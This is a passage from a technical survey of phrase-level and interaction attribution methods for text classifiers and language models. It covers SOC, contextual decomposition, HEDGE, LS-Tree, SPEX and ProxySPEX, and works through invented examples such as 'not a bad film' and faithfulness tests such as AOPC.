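The phrase's score has almost halved, although the phrase and its input to the unit haven't changed. Tanh is nearly flat between 2 and 3, so the phrase adds little to the unit's output once other words have raised the unit's input into that range.

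The output gate has a similar effect. Murdoch and colleagues left it whole because splitting it didn't improve their results, so it multiplies the phrase part by a number that depends on every word read so far.

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), a successor from 2019, changes the activation rule so that the phrase part passes through the activation function by itself. But the phrase's score still depends on the rest of the input, because ACD divides the bias of each linear layer in proportion to the sizes of the two parts. If the bias is 0.6 and the phrase contributes 1, the phrase gets the whole bias when the rest contributes 0, for a total of 1.6. When the rest contributes 2, the phrase gets a third of the bias, for a total of 1.2.

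Occlusion scores depend even more visibly on context. Sun and colleagues describe a test on the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The test deletes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats. "Advertisement" is the most important word in the first two steps and the least important in the third.

Jin and colleagues argue that a score must meet two requirements before a hierarchy of scores can show how words combine:

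- *Non-additivity*: a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores.
- *Context independence*: φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃) for any two texts x and x̃ that contain the phrase p.

Non-additivity is written as an inequality between a phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores, but this can't hold for every phrase. In "dull film", the words don't interact, so the phrase should score the sum of its parts. The sensible reading is that a method must allow a phrase's score to differ from that sum. Methods such as Integrated Gradients, which score a phrase by adding up its words' scores, cannot meet this requirement.

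Without context independence, the calculated interaction can have the wrong sign. In the opening example, subtracting the words' occlusion scores from the phrase's score gives 2 − 4 − 1.5 = −3.5. Subtracting the scores of the words shown alone gives the correct value, 2 − 0.5 − (−2) = 3.5.

### Resampling the neighbours

Jin and colleagues define a score that satisfies context independence by averaging over contexts:

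φ(p) = E[ s(x) − s(x with p blanked out) ]

E stands for the average, over all texts x that could contain the phrase, of the effect of occluding it. This average is hard to estimate from the training texts because most long phrases occur there once or never.

*Sampling and occlusion* (SOC) gets its contexts from a language model instead. Jin and colleagues train this model on the same texts as the predictor. To score a phrase, it replaces the N words next to the phrase with others that fit the phrase and the rest of the sentence. SOC then occludes the phrase in each version and averages the drops:

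φ(p, x) = (1/K) Σₖ [ s(xₖ) − s(xₖ with p blanked out) ]

Here xₖ is the text with the k-th set of sampled neighbours, and K is the number of samples. For the opening example, suppose the language model samples four words to stand before "good", and the invented classifier gives these margins for negative:

| Sampled word | With "good" | "good" blanked out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
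| a | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| not | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| really | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The average is −1.5, so SOC scores "good" as praise even though the original text contains "not good". SOC would give "good" about the same score in "very good", since the sampled neighbours would be similar.

In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues replaced 10 neighbouring words and drew 20 samples, so scoring each phrase took 40 runs of the predictor. They chose these numbers to balance quality against computation. Results kept improving with more samples, but replacing more neighbours helped at first and then made little difference, which suggests that phrases seldom interact with words far away. Sampling the neighbours also worked much better than blanking them out.

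*Sampling and contextual decomposition* (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It runs the network on the sampled texts, records the input to each activation function σ, and replaces the rule for activations with

β′ = (1/K) Σₖ [ σ(hₖ) − σ(hₖ − β) ]

Here hₖ is the recorded input for sample k. In the tanh unit, suppose the phrase part is 1 and the rest is 0, 2 and −2 in three samples. The differences are 0.76, 0.03 and 0.20, which average 0.33, so the phrase gets 0.33 whether the rest is 0 or 2 in the sentence being explained. For LSTMs, SCD also averages products over the samples, instead of discarding the terms that mix the phrase with other words.

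Both methods are only approximately independent of context, because they leave words more than N places away unchanged. SOC is simpler to use because it needs only the predictor's scores, while SCD needs rules for every operation in the network. For BERT, Jin and colleagues did not split the softmax functions. For short phrases, they also got better results by not splitting the step that rescales each layer's numbers.

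### Agreement with people's ratings

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) contains sentences from film reviews and people's sentiment ratings for the phrases in each sentence. Jin and colleagues trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM on whole sentences, without the phrase ratings, then correlated each method's phrase scores with those ratings.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 |
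| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| Phrase shown alone | 0.489 | 0.559 |
| Average over training texts | 0.474 | 0.496 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.307 | 0.473 |

GradSHAP estimates each word's Shapley value from gradients and adds these values up to score a phrase. On BERT, SOC's scores agree best with people's by a clear margin. On the LSTM, running the predictor on the phrase alone does almost as well as SOC with a small fraction of the computation.

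These results are stronger evidence for context independence than for non-additivity. Although GradSHAP adds up word scores, on BERT it comes within 0.003 of SCD, which doesn't. Resampling the neighbours raises occlusion from 0.408 to 0.663 and contextual decomposition from 0.307 to 0.602. Resampling may not account for all of the improvement over contextual decomposition, because SCD also changes other rules. Context dependence can't fully explain why contextual decomposition does so badly on BERT, since plain occlusion also depends on context and does better.

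The comparison favours context-independent scores because people rated the phrase rather than its effect on the predictor's output in a particular sentence. In the opening example, a score of +1.5 towards negative for "good" would count as a mistake, although it correctly measures the word's effect after "not". Checking whether the scores are faithful requires other tests, such as removing the highest-scoring words.

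The ranking also depends on the task. Each sentence in the TACRED dataset mentions two people, organisations or other items, and the predictor names the relation between them. Jin and colleagues compared word scores on this task with the weights of a simple linear classifier. For BERT, the correlation was 0.798 for SOC, 0.765 for plain occlusion and only 0.199 for showing each word alone. A relation depends on how several parts of a sentence fit together, so a single word shown by itself may reveal little about it.

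### When the phrase alone misleads

Showing the predictor only the phrase takes one run and gives a score that can't depend on the missing context, but a lone word is often an off-distribution input. To show how this can mislead, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with the labels reversed. It classified whole sentences as accurately as the original LSTM, but it treated "good" as negative when the word appeared alone.

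On this LSTM, the correlation of the phrase-alone scores with the linear classifier's word weights fell from 0.68 to −0.38, and their correlation with people's phrase ratings from 0.56 to 0.09. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases, because both methods always score the phrase inside a sentence. Nobody would normally train a classifier this way, but the experiment shows that a predictor can treat fragments very differently from sentences without losing accuracy.

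SOC still blanks out the phrase, which leaves a strange sentence when the phrase is long. Jin and colleagues suggest filling the gap by sampling from the language model again, but they found no evidence that this improved the scores on their data. Correlation with human ratings may be too indirect a measure to show the benefit.

### The average and the sentence at hand

The main objection to context independence is that it describes how the classifier treats a word on average, while someone explaining one prediction wants to know what happened in one sentence. The −1.5 for "good" is such an average. In the sentence being explained, "good" after "not" moved the margin 1.5 towards negative. When SOC replaces 10 neighbours, it rewrites at least half of a 20-word sentence before measuring anything.

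Jin and colleagues accept the description. They call their approach a global explanation, one that covers the model's behaviour in general, and note that researchers seldom use such methods for single predictions because the methods reveal average behaviour. But they argue that arranging the scores in a hierarchy makes them informative about the individual sentence. The hierarchy can show how words combine, which additive scores miss. In their experiments, people also preferred the resulting pictures. They add that users can combine different kinds of explanation.

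The argument about the hierarchy is persuasive up to a point. A reader who sees −1.5 for "good" and +2 for "not good" learns that the classifier normally treats "good" as praise and that "not" reverses it. Longer phrases have fewer neighbours left to replace, and the score of the whole text involves no averaging over neighbours. But an effect between distant words becomes visible only in a phrase that contains both. In "They said it would be good and it was not", the reversal would appear only near the top of the hierarchy, where the phrase contains so many other words that it's hard to tell which of them caused the change.

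The preference for the pictures is weaker support, because it shows only that they are plausible.

Average behaviour is useful for some purposes. Jin and colleagues also used their scores to collect phrases that a predictor treats as evidence for a label wherever they occur. The sentiment phrases included "insight and honesty" and "kill the suspense". The relation phrases included "chief engineer of the", followed by an organisation, as evidence that someone is a senior member of it. Someone auditing a classifier could read such a list to find phrases it should not rely on, without looking at individual predictions.

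To explain a single prediction, it makes sense to report a phrase's SOC score next to its plain occlusion score, which takes very little extra computation. If the two agree, the phrase has its usual effect in this sentence. If they differ as much as −1.5 and +1.5, the surrounding words have changed its effect, and it is worth looking for the word responsible.

### Attention layers and longer texts

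BERT and the LSTMs in these experiments are now old, and contextual decomposition has since been used for circuit discovery in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for attention, the operation that passes information between words in a transformer. Attention multiplies a query from one position by a key from another to decide how much information passes. The paper's rule gives the phrase part only the product of its own query and key parts, and assigns everything else to the rest.

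They use the split to find circuits, the small sets of components inside a model that carry out a particular task. Here β can represent the contribution of any component, not just a phrase in the input. The method finds circuits in seconds, while an earlier one often took hours. But their linear layers still divide the bias in proportion to the two parts, so phrase scores computed with these rules would depend on context, as with ACD.

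Research on scoring inputs to language models has turned to finding interactions directly. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that can handle more than 1,000 input features, such as words. The method blanks out many combinations of features and finds the interactions that best explain the changes in output. It assumes that only a few interactions matter, and it can fail if many do.

SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that when several features interact in a language model, smaller groups of those features usually interact too. It fits many small decision trees to the model's outputs on texts with words blanked out, then extracts the important interactions from the trees. ProxySPEX reconstructed the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately, which suggests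 that interactions still matter in language models, not only in LSTMs.

Unlike phrase scores, these interactions can link words at opposite ends of a text, so they could capture the distant "not" that SOC has trouble with. But they are harder to read. *SPEX* says that going through them by hand can be slow and calls for better ways of displaying them. The method also relies on off-distribution inputs.

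SOC also takes a lot of computation for long texts. A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases of neighbouring words, counting single words and the whole sentence, so scoring them all with 20 samples each takes 8,400 runs of the predictor. Scoring only the groups in a grammatical tree that joins two groups at a time reduces this to 39 groups and 1,560 runs.

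## Building the hierarchy

SOC and contextual decomposition can score any phrase, but they don't determine which phrases to score. A hierarchy that joins two neighbouring groups at a time keeps the number of scores small, but a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion such hierarchies, so a program needs a rule for picking one. The rule deserves as much scrutiny as the scores, because the reader never sees the phrases it leaves out.

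### Merging words into phrases

ACD works upwards from single words. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) illustrates this with "not very good". ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative.

To begin, ACD scores every word with contextual decomposition. It puts the highest-scoring word into the hierarchy, along with any others that score nearly as high. For each group it has just added, it forms candidates by attaching the next word on the left or the right, and ranks them by how much the extra word adds:

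priority = score(phrase with the extra word) − score(phrase)

It then adds the best candidates and repeats these steps until the hierarchy includes every word.

This difference includes the added word's own score as well as any interaction. Suppose the predictor's score for "negative" is 3 for "dull", 0 for "film" and 3 for "dull film", so the words don't interact. Starting from "film", the candidate "dull film" still gets a priority of 3, because the formula doesn't subtract the score of "dull" alone. ACD can therefore join words that don't affect each other because one of them has a high score.

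In one review, an LSTM scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. It made a mistake only when the two phrases were combined, labelling the result positive. Singh and colleagues suggest that it had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them. That is possible, but the result would also be positive if the praise simply outweighed the criticism. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the combined phrase's score with the sum of the two separate scores.

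The merging procedure works with any score for groups of words, so someone could run it with SOC instead.

### Splitting at the lowest interaction

HEDGE works in the opposite direction. At each step it considers every group in the current division P of the text and every place where it could cut that group in two. It makes the cut with the lowest interaction between the two halves:

min over groups in P, min over cuts in the group, of φ(left half, right half | P)

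It then scores the two new groups and looks for the next cut.

The interaction between the halves j₁ and j₂ is an average of the double difference γ from the start of this report, over sets S of surrounding groups:

φ(j₁, j₂ | P) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × γ(j₁, j₂, S)

Here M is the number of groups in the calculation, including j₁ and j₂. The outputs inside γ are probabilities of the predicted label when padding replaces every word outside the chosen groups. If S could include any group in the text, the number of sets would double with every cut. Chen and colleagues therefore use only the m nearest groups, and set m to 2. They justify this by assuming that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Words further away are always replaced by padding, so late cuts in a long sentence depend on the predictor's response to a few words among a lot of padding.

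The importance of a phrase p is the predictor's preference for its predicted label ŷ when only p is visible:

ψ(p) = f_ŷ(p) − max f_y′(p), over all other labels y′

This is the method of showing a phrase alone, so it can mislead in the same way when the fragment is an off-distribution input.

### Four words, three cuts

Suppose a classifier labels "not a bad film" positive. These are its invented probabilities for "positive" when only some of the words are visible.

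| Visible words | Positive | Visible words | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | bad film | 0.10 |
| not | 0.40 | a … film | 0.55 |
| a | 0.50 | not … film | 0.45 |
| bad | 0.10 | not a bad | 0.80 |
| film | 0.55 | a bad film | 0.10 |
| not a | 0.45 | not a … film | 0.50 |
| a bad | 0.10 | all four | 0.85 |

For the first cut there are no surrounding groups, so each interaction needs only four outputs.

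| Cut | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| not / a bad film | 0.85 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 | 0.85 |
| not a / bad film | 0.85 − 0.45 − 0.10 + 0.50 | 0.80 |
| not a bad / film | 0.85 − 0.80 − 0.55 + 0.50 | 0.00 |

HEDGE separates "film", which becomes a surrounding group. HEDGE can now cut "not a bad" in two places. For each cut, the formula averages the interaction with "film" blank and with "film" visible. The average is 0.825 for "not / a bad" (from 0.80 and 0.85) and 0.775 for "not a / bad" (from 0.75 and 0.80). HEDGE makes the second cut because its average is lower, and only "not a" is left to divide.

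With two labels, the importance of a group is its probability of "positive" minus its probability of "negative".

| Cuts made | Groups and their importance |
|---|---|
| 0 | not a bad film +0.70 |
| 1 | not a bad +0.60, film +0.10 |
| 2 | not a −0.10, bad −0.80, film +0.10 |
| 3 | not −0.20, a 0.00, bad −0.80, film +0.10 |

Read from the bottom, the table shows that "bad" is strongly negative until it joins "not a", when the phrase becomes positive. Chen and colleagues report a real example. BERT correctly classified a positive review, and HEDGE's first cut separated out "not a bad". An LSTM labelled the same review negative, and its hierarchy showed no interaction between "not" and "bad".

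HEDGE cuts where the interaction score is lowest, which can be at a strong negative interaction, although Chen and colleagues describe the cut as the weakest interaction. Suppose a review that the classifier labels positive contains the phrase "not good". The probability of "positive" is 0.5 with both words blank, 0.4 with only "not", 0.9 with only "good" and 0.2 with both. The interaction is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.6, so HEDGE would split this phrase before separating an unrelated word whose interaction is zero. The hierarchy may therefore break up phrases that count against the prediction, and the reader would not see that the classifier had accounted for the negation. Minimising the absolute value of the interaction would avoid this.

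A program could also use the interaction formula to build the hierarchy by merging words. Chen and colleagues tried this with an LSTM on the phrase "a waste of good performance", and the program merged "waste" and "good" only at the top of the hierarchy. They explain that the approximation is worst at the bottom level, which has the most groups, and that early errors carry over into later merges.

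Another difficulty in the four-word example is that tiny differences decide the first merge, because no pair of neighbours contains both "not" and "bad". With the other words blank, the interactions are 0.05 for "not a", 0.00 for "a bad" and −0.05 for "bad film". If "bad film" had had the largest interaction by a small margin, "not" and "bad" would have appeared together only in the whole text. Splitting has the opposite weakness, because the first cut depends on long fragments and permanently separates the two sides.

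### Taking the tree from grammar

A third option is to use a grammar program to group the words. *LS-Tree* (2019) uses a constituency parse, a tree that divides a sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, then words. Chen and Jordan argue that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as explanations. The predictor runs once for each group in the tree, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to sentence length.

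The method looks for word scores ψᵢ that add up as closely as possible to the predictor's output for every group:

min Σ_S [ v(S) − Σ_{i in S} ψᵢ ]²

For each group S in the tree, v(S) is the log probability of the chosen label when only S is visible, minus its log probability when the text is empty.

If the model's output for a group of words differs from the sum of the words' scores, the words interact. To locate the interaction, Chen and Jordan fit the scores twice, with and without the group. Both fits leave out the larger groups that contain it. The interaction score is the total change in the word scores between the two fits.

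One tree for "not a bad film" groups "a bad film" as a phrase and joins "not" to it at the top. If we use the probabilities above minus 0.5 instead of log probabilities, the word scores in "a bad film" add up to −0.35, while the phrase scores −0.40. Including the phrase in the fit changes the word scores by a total of only −0.04. At the top, the fitted word scores add up to −0.49, but the whole text scores +0.35. Including the whole text changes the scores by +0.53, so the interaction appears where "not" joins the rest.

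This is the right place, but the tree never scores "not a bad", the phrase that HEDGE found. A grammatical tree also can't contain "waste of good", so it can't show when a predictor groups words in ways a reader would not. But two predictors get the same groups, which makes them easy to compare. In the sentence containing "but perilously slight", BERT's strongest interaction was between that phrase and "funny", which suggests that BERT had learned how "but" sets up a contrast, something a model that only counts words could not learn.

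For longer texts, Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and join the resulting trees at the top. They don't examine interactions between sentences, so a final sentence that contradicts everything before it would not stand out.

### Do neighbouring words interact most?

ACD and HEDGE can only group neighbouring words. The best direct evidence on whether this is reasonable comes from *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), which measured interactions between pairs of tokens while GPT-2 and BERT predicted words. The measure takes the double difference for each output separately, then divides the overall size of these differences by the size of the full output. It is therefore never negative and can't show whether two words reinforce or weaken each other.

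In both models, the interaction between two tokens weakened as they moved further apart and as the pair moved away from the token the model was predicting. But the decline was gradual over the plotted distances of one to six tokens. GPT-2's averages stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.62, so tokens six places apart still interacted a good deal.

Singhvi and colleagues tested whether grammar is related to how much two words interact. They counted the grammatical links connecting the words and compared only pairs the same distance apart. In GPT-2, pairs with fewer links between them interacted more, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.09. Even −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank, though the paper calls the correlation strong. In BERT, some correlations were positive and others negative.

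The direction of the comparison also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), cut texts to 50 tokens and reported that BERT's interactions followed grammar more closely than GPT-2's. The published version cut texts to 20 tokens and reported the reverse. Because the effect is weak and its direction differs between versions, it is poor support for using a parse tree to represent what the predictor does.

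The result for idioms is clearer. In both models, words in the same fixed expression interacted more than other pairs the same distance apart. The effect was larger for expressions whose meaning doesn't follow from their words, such as "close call", than for ones in which each word keeps its meaning, such as "near miss". Both kinds consist of words that often occur together, so frequency alone can't explain the difference. This supports scoring such expressions as units.

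The study therefore supports grouping neighbours by default. It supports HEDGE's limit of two surrounding groups only indirectly, because that limit concerns how other words affect a pair's interaction, and the study measured only pairs. Both models also predicted words in short texts rather than classifying reviews, and an average is little help in judging a particular sentence where a distant "not" reverses the meaning.

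In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested interaction methods on models trained to perfection on artificial languages. They had written the languages' rules themselves, so they knew what the methods should find. Some methods recovered the rules, but only in particular configurations, so a method may miss a grammatical pattern that the model has learned.

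### Grouping words that are far apart

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, drop the requirement that groups be continuous. They point out that a transformer relates all the words of a text to each other at once, however far apart they are. In one of their examples, BERT has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words that matter are "available" in one and "has a" in the other. A method that joins only neighbours can't group these words without including nearly everything between them.

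Their method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are. It measures the interaction by how much each group's attribution changes when the other is missing:

φ(c₁, c₂) = | a(c₁) − a(c₁, without c₂) | + | a(c₂) − a(c₂, without c₁) |

Here a stands for any attribution method. In the four-word example, the occlusion score of "bad" is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 when "not" is visible and 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45 when "not" is blank, a change of 0.80. The score of "not" also changes by 0.80 when "bad" is blank, so φ is 1.60. For "not" and "film", φ is only 0.10. The program can merge "not" and "bad" first and leave out the word "a" between them. Because the formula uses absolute values, the program also finds combinations that count against the prediction.

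Merging any two groups takes more computation than merging only neighbours. With 20 words, unrestricted merging requires 361 comparisons if the program reuses earlier results, while merging only neighbours requires at most 54. With 200 words, unrestricted merging requires nearly 40,000. Ju and colleagues used occlusion and LIME for the attributions, and they warn that every comparison takes a lot of computation with a method like LIME, which has to sample many altered texts. Unrestricted merging still seems worthwhile, since it did better in their word-removal tests than the same method with neighbours only.

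The picture also becomes harder to read, because a scattered group of words can't appear as a block above them the way a continuous phrase can. Ju and colleagues show only the new group at each level, for example "good, lively" and then "entertains, good, lively". The reader has to find these words in the sentence and work out what connects them.

### A faster tree, with grammar built in

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, try to reduce the computation needed to group distant words. Their Poincaré method replaces most of the comparisons with distances between words in a hyperbolic space, a curved space with increasing room towards its edge. This suits trees, which have more branches further from the root.

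The method trains two projections that place each word's embedding in this space. One brings words close to the label that they suggest. The other reproduces a grammatical tree, so that a word's distance from the centre matches its depth in the tree. For each pair of words, the method then calculates a cost:

cost = −(effect of removing the pair) + α₁ × (distance in meaning) + α₂ × (average depth in the grammatical tree)

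The method sorts the pairs and joins the lowest-weight ones first, as a standard algorithm does to connect towns with the least total road. The grouping step takes time proportional to n² log n, compared with n³ for the older methods. On Yelp reviews, the method built a hierarchy in 2.2 seconds on average. Ju and colleagues' method took 16.2 seconds with occlusion and 20.4 with LIME, and HEDGE took 70.3. These times don't include training the projections.

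Chen, Li and colleagues call their measure of a word's effect a Shapley contribution, but their formula, f(X) − f(X without the word), is occlusion. They argue that averaging over word orders is unnecessary because attention doesn't depend on order and the model can fill in blanks. But without that average, the method has occlusion's problem with words that support the same prediction, such as "superb" and "excellent".

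The two distance terms are a bigger concern for faithfulness. They can group words because a grammar program would group them, even if the predictor doesn't combine them. For "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", the grammar term puts "center" in a group with "temperature" and "earth". Without that term, the group contains a second "the" instead of "center". Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that grammar helps to build convincing hierarchies, which is a claim about plausibility.

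### A thousand words and a handful of groups

In a long input, even pairs of words are too numerous to test one at a time, since 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs. Language models also produce text instead of a label, so the explanation needs a number other than a label's score to divide among the parts of the input. For such tasks, *SPEX* uses the probability the model assigns to its original answer after some of the input is blanked out. The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents.

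SPEX writes the output for a set S of visible words as a sum over all possible groups T:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|T ∩ S| F(T)

Each group has a fixed Fourier coefficient, F(T), which is added when an even number of the group's words are visible and subtracted otherwise. For the earlier "not good", with margins of 0, 0.5, −2 and 2, the coefficients are 0.125 for the empty group, −1.125 for "not", 0.125 for "good" and 0.875 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction of 3.5, so a large coefficient for a pair again means that its words affect each other.

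A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients. SPEX can find the large ones only if nearly all the others are close to zero. It blanks out words in patterns that sort the coefficients into batches, and calculates the sum of each batch. If a batch contains just one large coefficient, SPEX can identify its group by shifting the patterns. Each shift keeps or reverses the coefficient's sign, depending on which words are in the group, so the series of signs encodes the group. The shifts follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can decode the group even when small coefficients from other groups flip some of the signs.

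For a text of 100 words, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, even though there are about 75 million possible groups of five words alone. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 words takes only about 30,000.

A tree of neighbouring words cannot isolate a group of words that are spread over the text, even when that group affects the prediction. In one example, GPT-4o mini was given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Asked whether it was true or false that "you should not pull the lever", it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values for single words attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" acted as a group to push the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests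 that the model was responding to the famous version of the problem rather than the one it was given.

### Larger groups that contain smaller ones

ProxySPEX's tenfold saving in runs depends on the assumption that large groups rarely matter unless smaller groups inside them matter too. Butler and colleagues tested this by listing the groups with the k largest coefficients for an input. They removed each word from a group in turn and counted how often the remaining group was also on the list. If the list consists of the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three each score 1. The last scores 1/2 because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the average is 7/8.

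On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this rate was always above 80%. The models, a version of BERT and the image-and-text model CLIP, were relatively small, so the finding may not carry over to today's large language models. The samples also included only coefficients that SPEX could find.

Part of the result follows from how the coefficients work. Suppose the output is 1 if two words are both visible and 0 otherwise. Neither word has any effect alone, so the output comes entirely from their interaction. Yet the Fourier coefficients are 0.25 for the pair and −0.25 for each word, which are equal in size. A high rate therefore doesn't show that the smaller groups have effects of their own. But it is still useful for the search, which only needs the coefficients of smaller groups to lead it to those of larger groups.

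ProxySPEX finds groups of words with gradient-boosted decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. A tree tests one word, then another, so it reaches a group of three through smaller groups. The method then calculates the coefficients directly from the trees, without running the text model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the model's outputs as well as the full set.

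The main experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 words. This number grows almost in proportion to length, and for 1,000 words even the lower end is about 20,000. Running time falls by less than the number of runs does, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the sentiment task and five times as fast on captioning. The trees can miss important groups that don't contain smaller important ones, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

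### A tree of phrases and a hierarchy of interactions

The outputs of HEDGE and ProxySPEX are easy to confuse because papers call both hierarchical. HEDGE produces a tree of phrases, in which each word belongs to exactly one group at every level. ProxySPEX produces a list of interactions, which can share words. In "not funny or clever", for example, the word "not" reverses both adjectives. A tree has to join "not" to one of them first, while a list of interactions can include both "not" with "funny" and "not" with "clever".

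| | Tree of phrases | Hierarchy of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Two groups overlap only if one contains the other | Any groups can overlap |
| Coverage | Every word, up to the whole text | Only groups with a large effect of their own |
| Number for each group | The contribution of the whole group | The part that smaller groups don't explain |
| "not funny or clever" | "not funny", "or clever", then the whole | {not, funny} and {not, clever} |

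The numbers are also easy to misread. In "not a bad film", HEDGE gives "bad" a score of −0.80 and "not a bad" a score of +0.60. The second score already includes the effect of "bad", so adding the two would count that effect twice. By contrast, the terms in a list of interactions add up to the output once each has the right sign.

A tree is easier to read as a sentence, but the list better describes what the model does with words that interact with several others. ProxySPEX produces a formula that estimates the model's output for any set of visible words. A program could combine the two approaches by using this formula instead of the model to decide where to cut a tree, though the tree would then be only as faithful to the model as the formula is.

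### From paragraphs to words

MExGen, a 2024 method for models that generate text, gets its hierarchy from the layout of the document. According to *SPEX*, it first scores large units such as paragraphs, then moves on to sentences or words. It doesn't explicitly calculate interactions, so its levels show where the important text is but not how the parts combine.

Working from the top down requires fewer altered texts because it scores individual words in only part of the document. For a document of ten paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words, scoring all 1,000 words by occlusion takes 1,000 altered texts. Scoring the ten paragraphs, then the ten sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs, then the 40 words in the two highest-scoring sentences takes 60.

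This shortcut can miss important material at the first step. Like "superb" and "excellent", two paragraphs that state the same fact can both get scores near zero, so the program never searches their contents. Blanking out pairs of paragraphs would reveal the overlap, and ten paragraphs make only 45 pairs, so testing them before narrowing the search is worthwhile. ProxySPEX can then look for interactions among the remaining words. For 40 words, the smallest budget in the experiments comes to about 430 runs.

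## Testing the scores by removing words

Agreement with people's ratings can't show that attribution scores are faithful, because a predictor may rely on words that people would ignore. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced the questions with empty text. The model gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. In those cases a faithful method might well give the question a low score, although a person would mark it as essential.

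Most tests of faithfulness therefore use the predictor itself. A program removes the words with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on those words.

### How far the probability falls

The most common measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) − p(ŷᵢ | x̃ᵢ) ]

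Here N is the number of texts, ŷᵢ is the label the predictor gives to text xᵢ, and x̃ᵢ is xᵢ without the highest-scoring k% of its words. A higher value is better. The name comes from a version that removes words step by step and averages the falls after each step. The HEDGE paper and later papers that compare other methods with HEDGE report the fall at a single value of k, usually 10 or 20.

The invented classifier from the previous section gives "not a bad film" a 0.85 probability of being positive. When k is 25, the program removes one of the four words. Occlusion gives "not" the highest score (assuming "a" hardly matters), while the bottom row of HEDGE's hierarchy gives "film" the highest.

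| Scores from | Word removed | Probability afterwards | Fall | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | not | 0.10 | 0.75 | −2.14 |
| HEDGE, bottom row | film | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

If the probability for a second text fell by 0.25 with occlusion, the method's AOPC over the two texts would be (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.50.

The last column contains the terms of a related measure, log-odds:

Log-odds(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ log [ p(ŷᵢ | x̃ᵢ) / p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

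Here x̃ᵢ is the text with the top r% of words replaced by padding, and a lower score is better. Despite its name, the score averages the logarithms of ratios of probabilities, not of odds. It gives more weight than AOPC to texts whose probability falls close to zero. A further fall from 0.10 to 0.01 raises a text's AOPC term by only 0.09 but lowers its log ratio by 2.30, so a few texts can dominate the average.

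The two measures can rank methods differently. When Chen and colleagues tested seven methods on BERT with film review sentences, HEDGE came first on both. Occlusion came second on AOPC, with 0.464 against HEDGE's 0.479, but sixth on log-odds. The formulas may not fully explain this gap, because the researchers deleted words for AOPC but replaced them with padding for log-odds.

### What the bottom row leaves out

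Chen and colleagues used only single words from HEDGE's hierarchy in these tests. HEDGE's score for a word is the predictor's margin for its label when only that word is visible, so it doesn't depend on where HEDGE cuts the text. A version that cut every text at random would get exactly the same AOPC and log-odds. The results therefore support HEDGE's word scores but are not evidence about its hierarchy. In the example, HEDGE does much worse than occlusion even though its hierarchy correctly gives "not a bad" a score of +0.60, because the test doesn't use that phrase's score.

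Their third measure, the cohesion score, does use phrases. A program takes the highest-scoring phrase out of the text and puts its words back one at a time in random places. "Not a bad film" might become "bad film not a". The score is the average fall in probability over 100 such shuffles:

cohesion = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Q) Σ_q [ p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) − p(ŷᵢ | x̄ᵢ,q) ]

Here x̄ᵢ,q is the q-th shuffled version of text xᵢ, and Q is 100. If the words of the phrase work together, separating them should lower the probability.

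For an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on review sentences and 0.050 on full reviews. ACD, which builds its hierarchy by merging, scored 0.015 and 0.038, so the differences are about one percentage point or less. For BERT, HEDGE scored 0.124 and 0.103, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that BERT uses context more.

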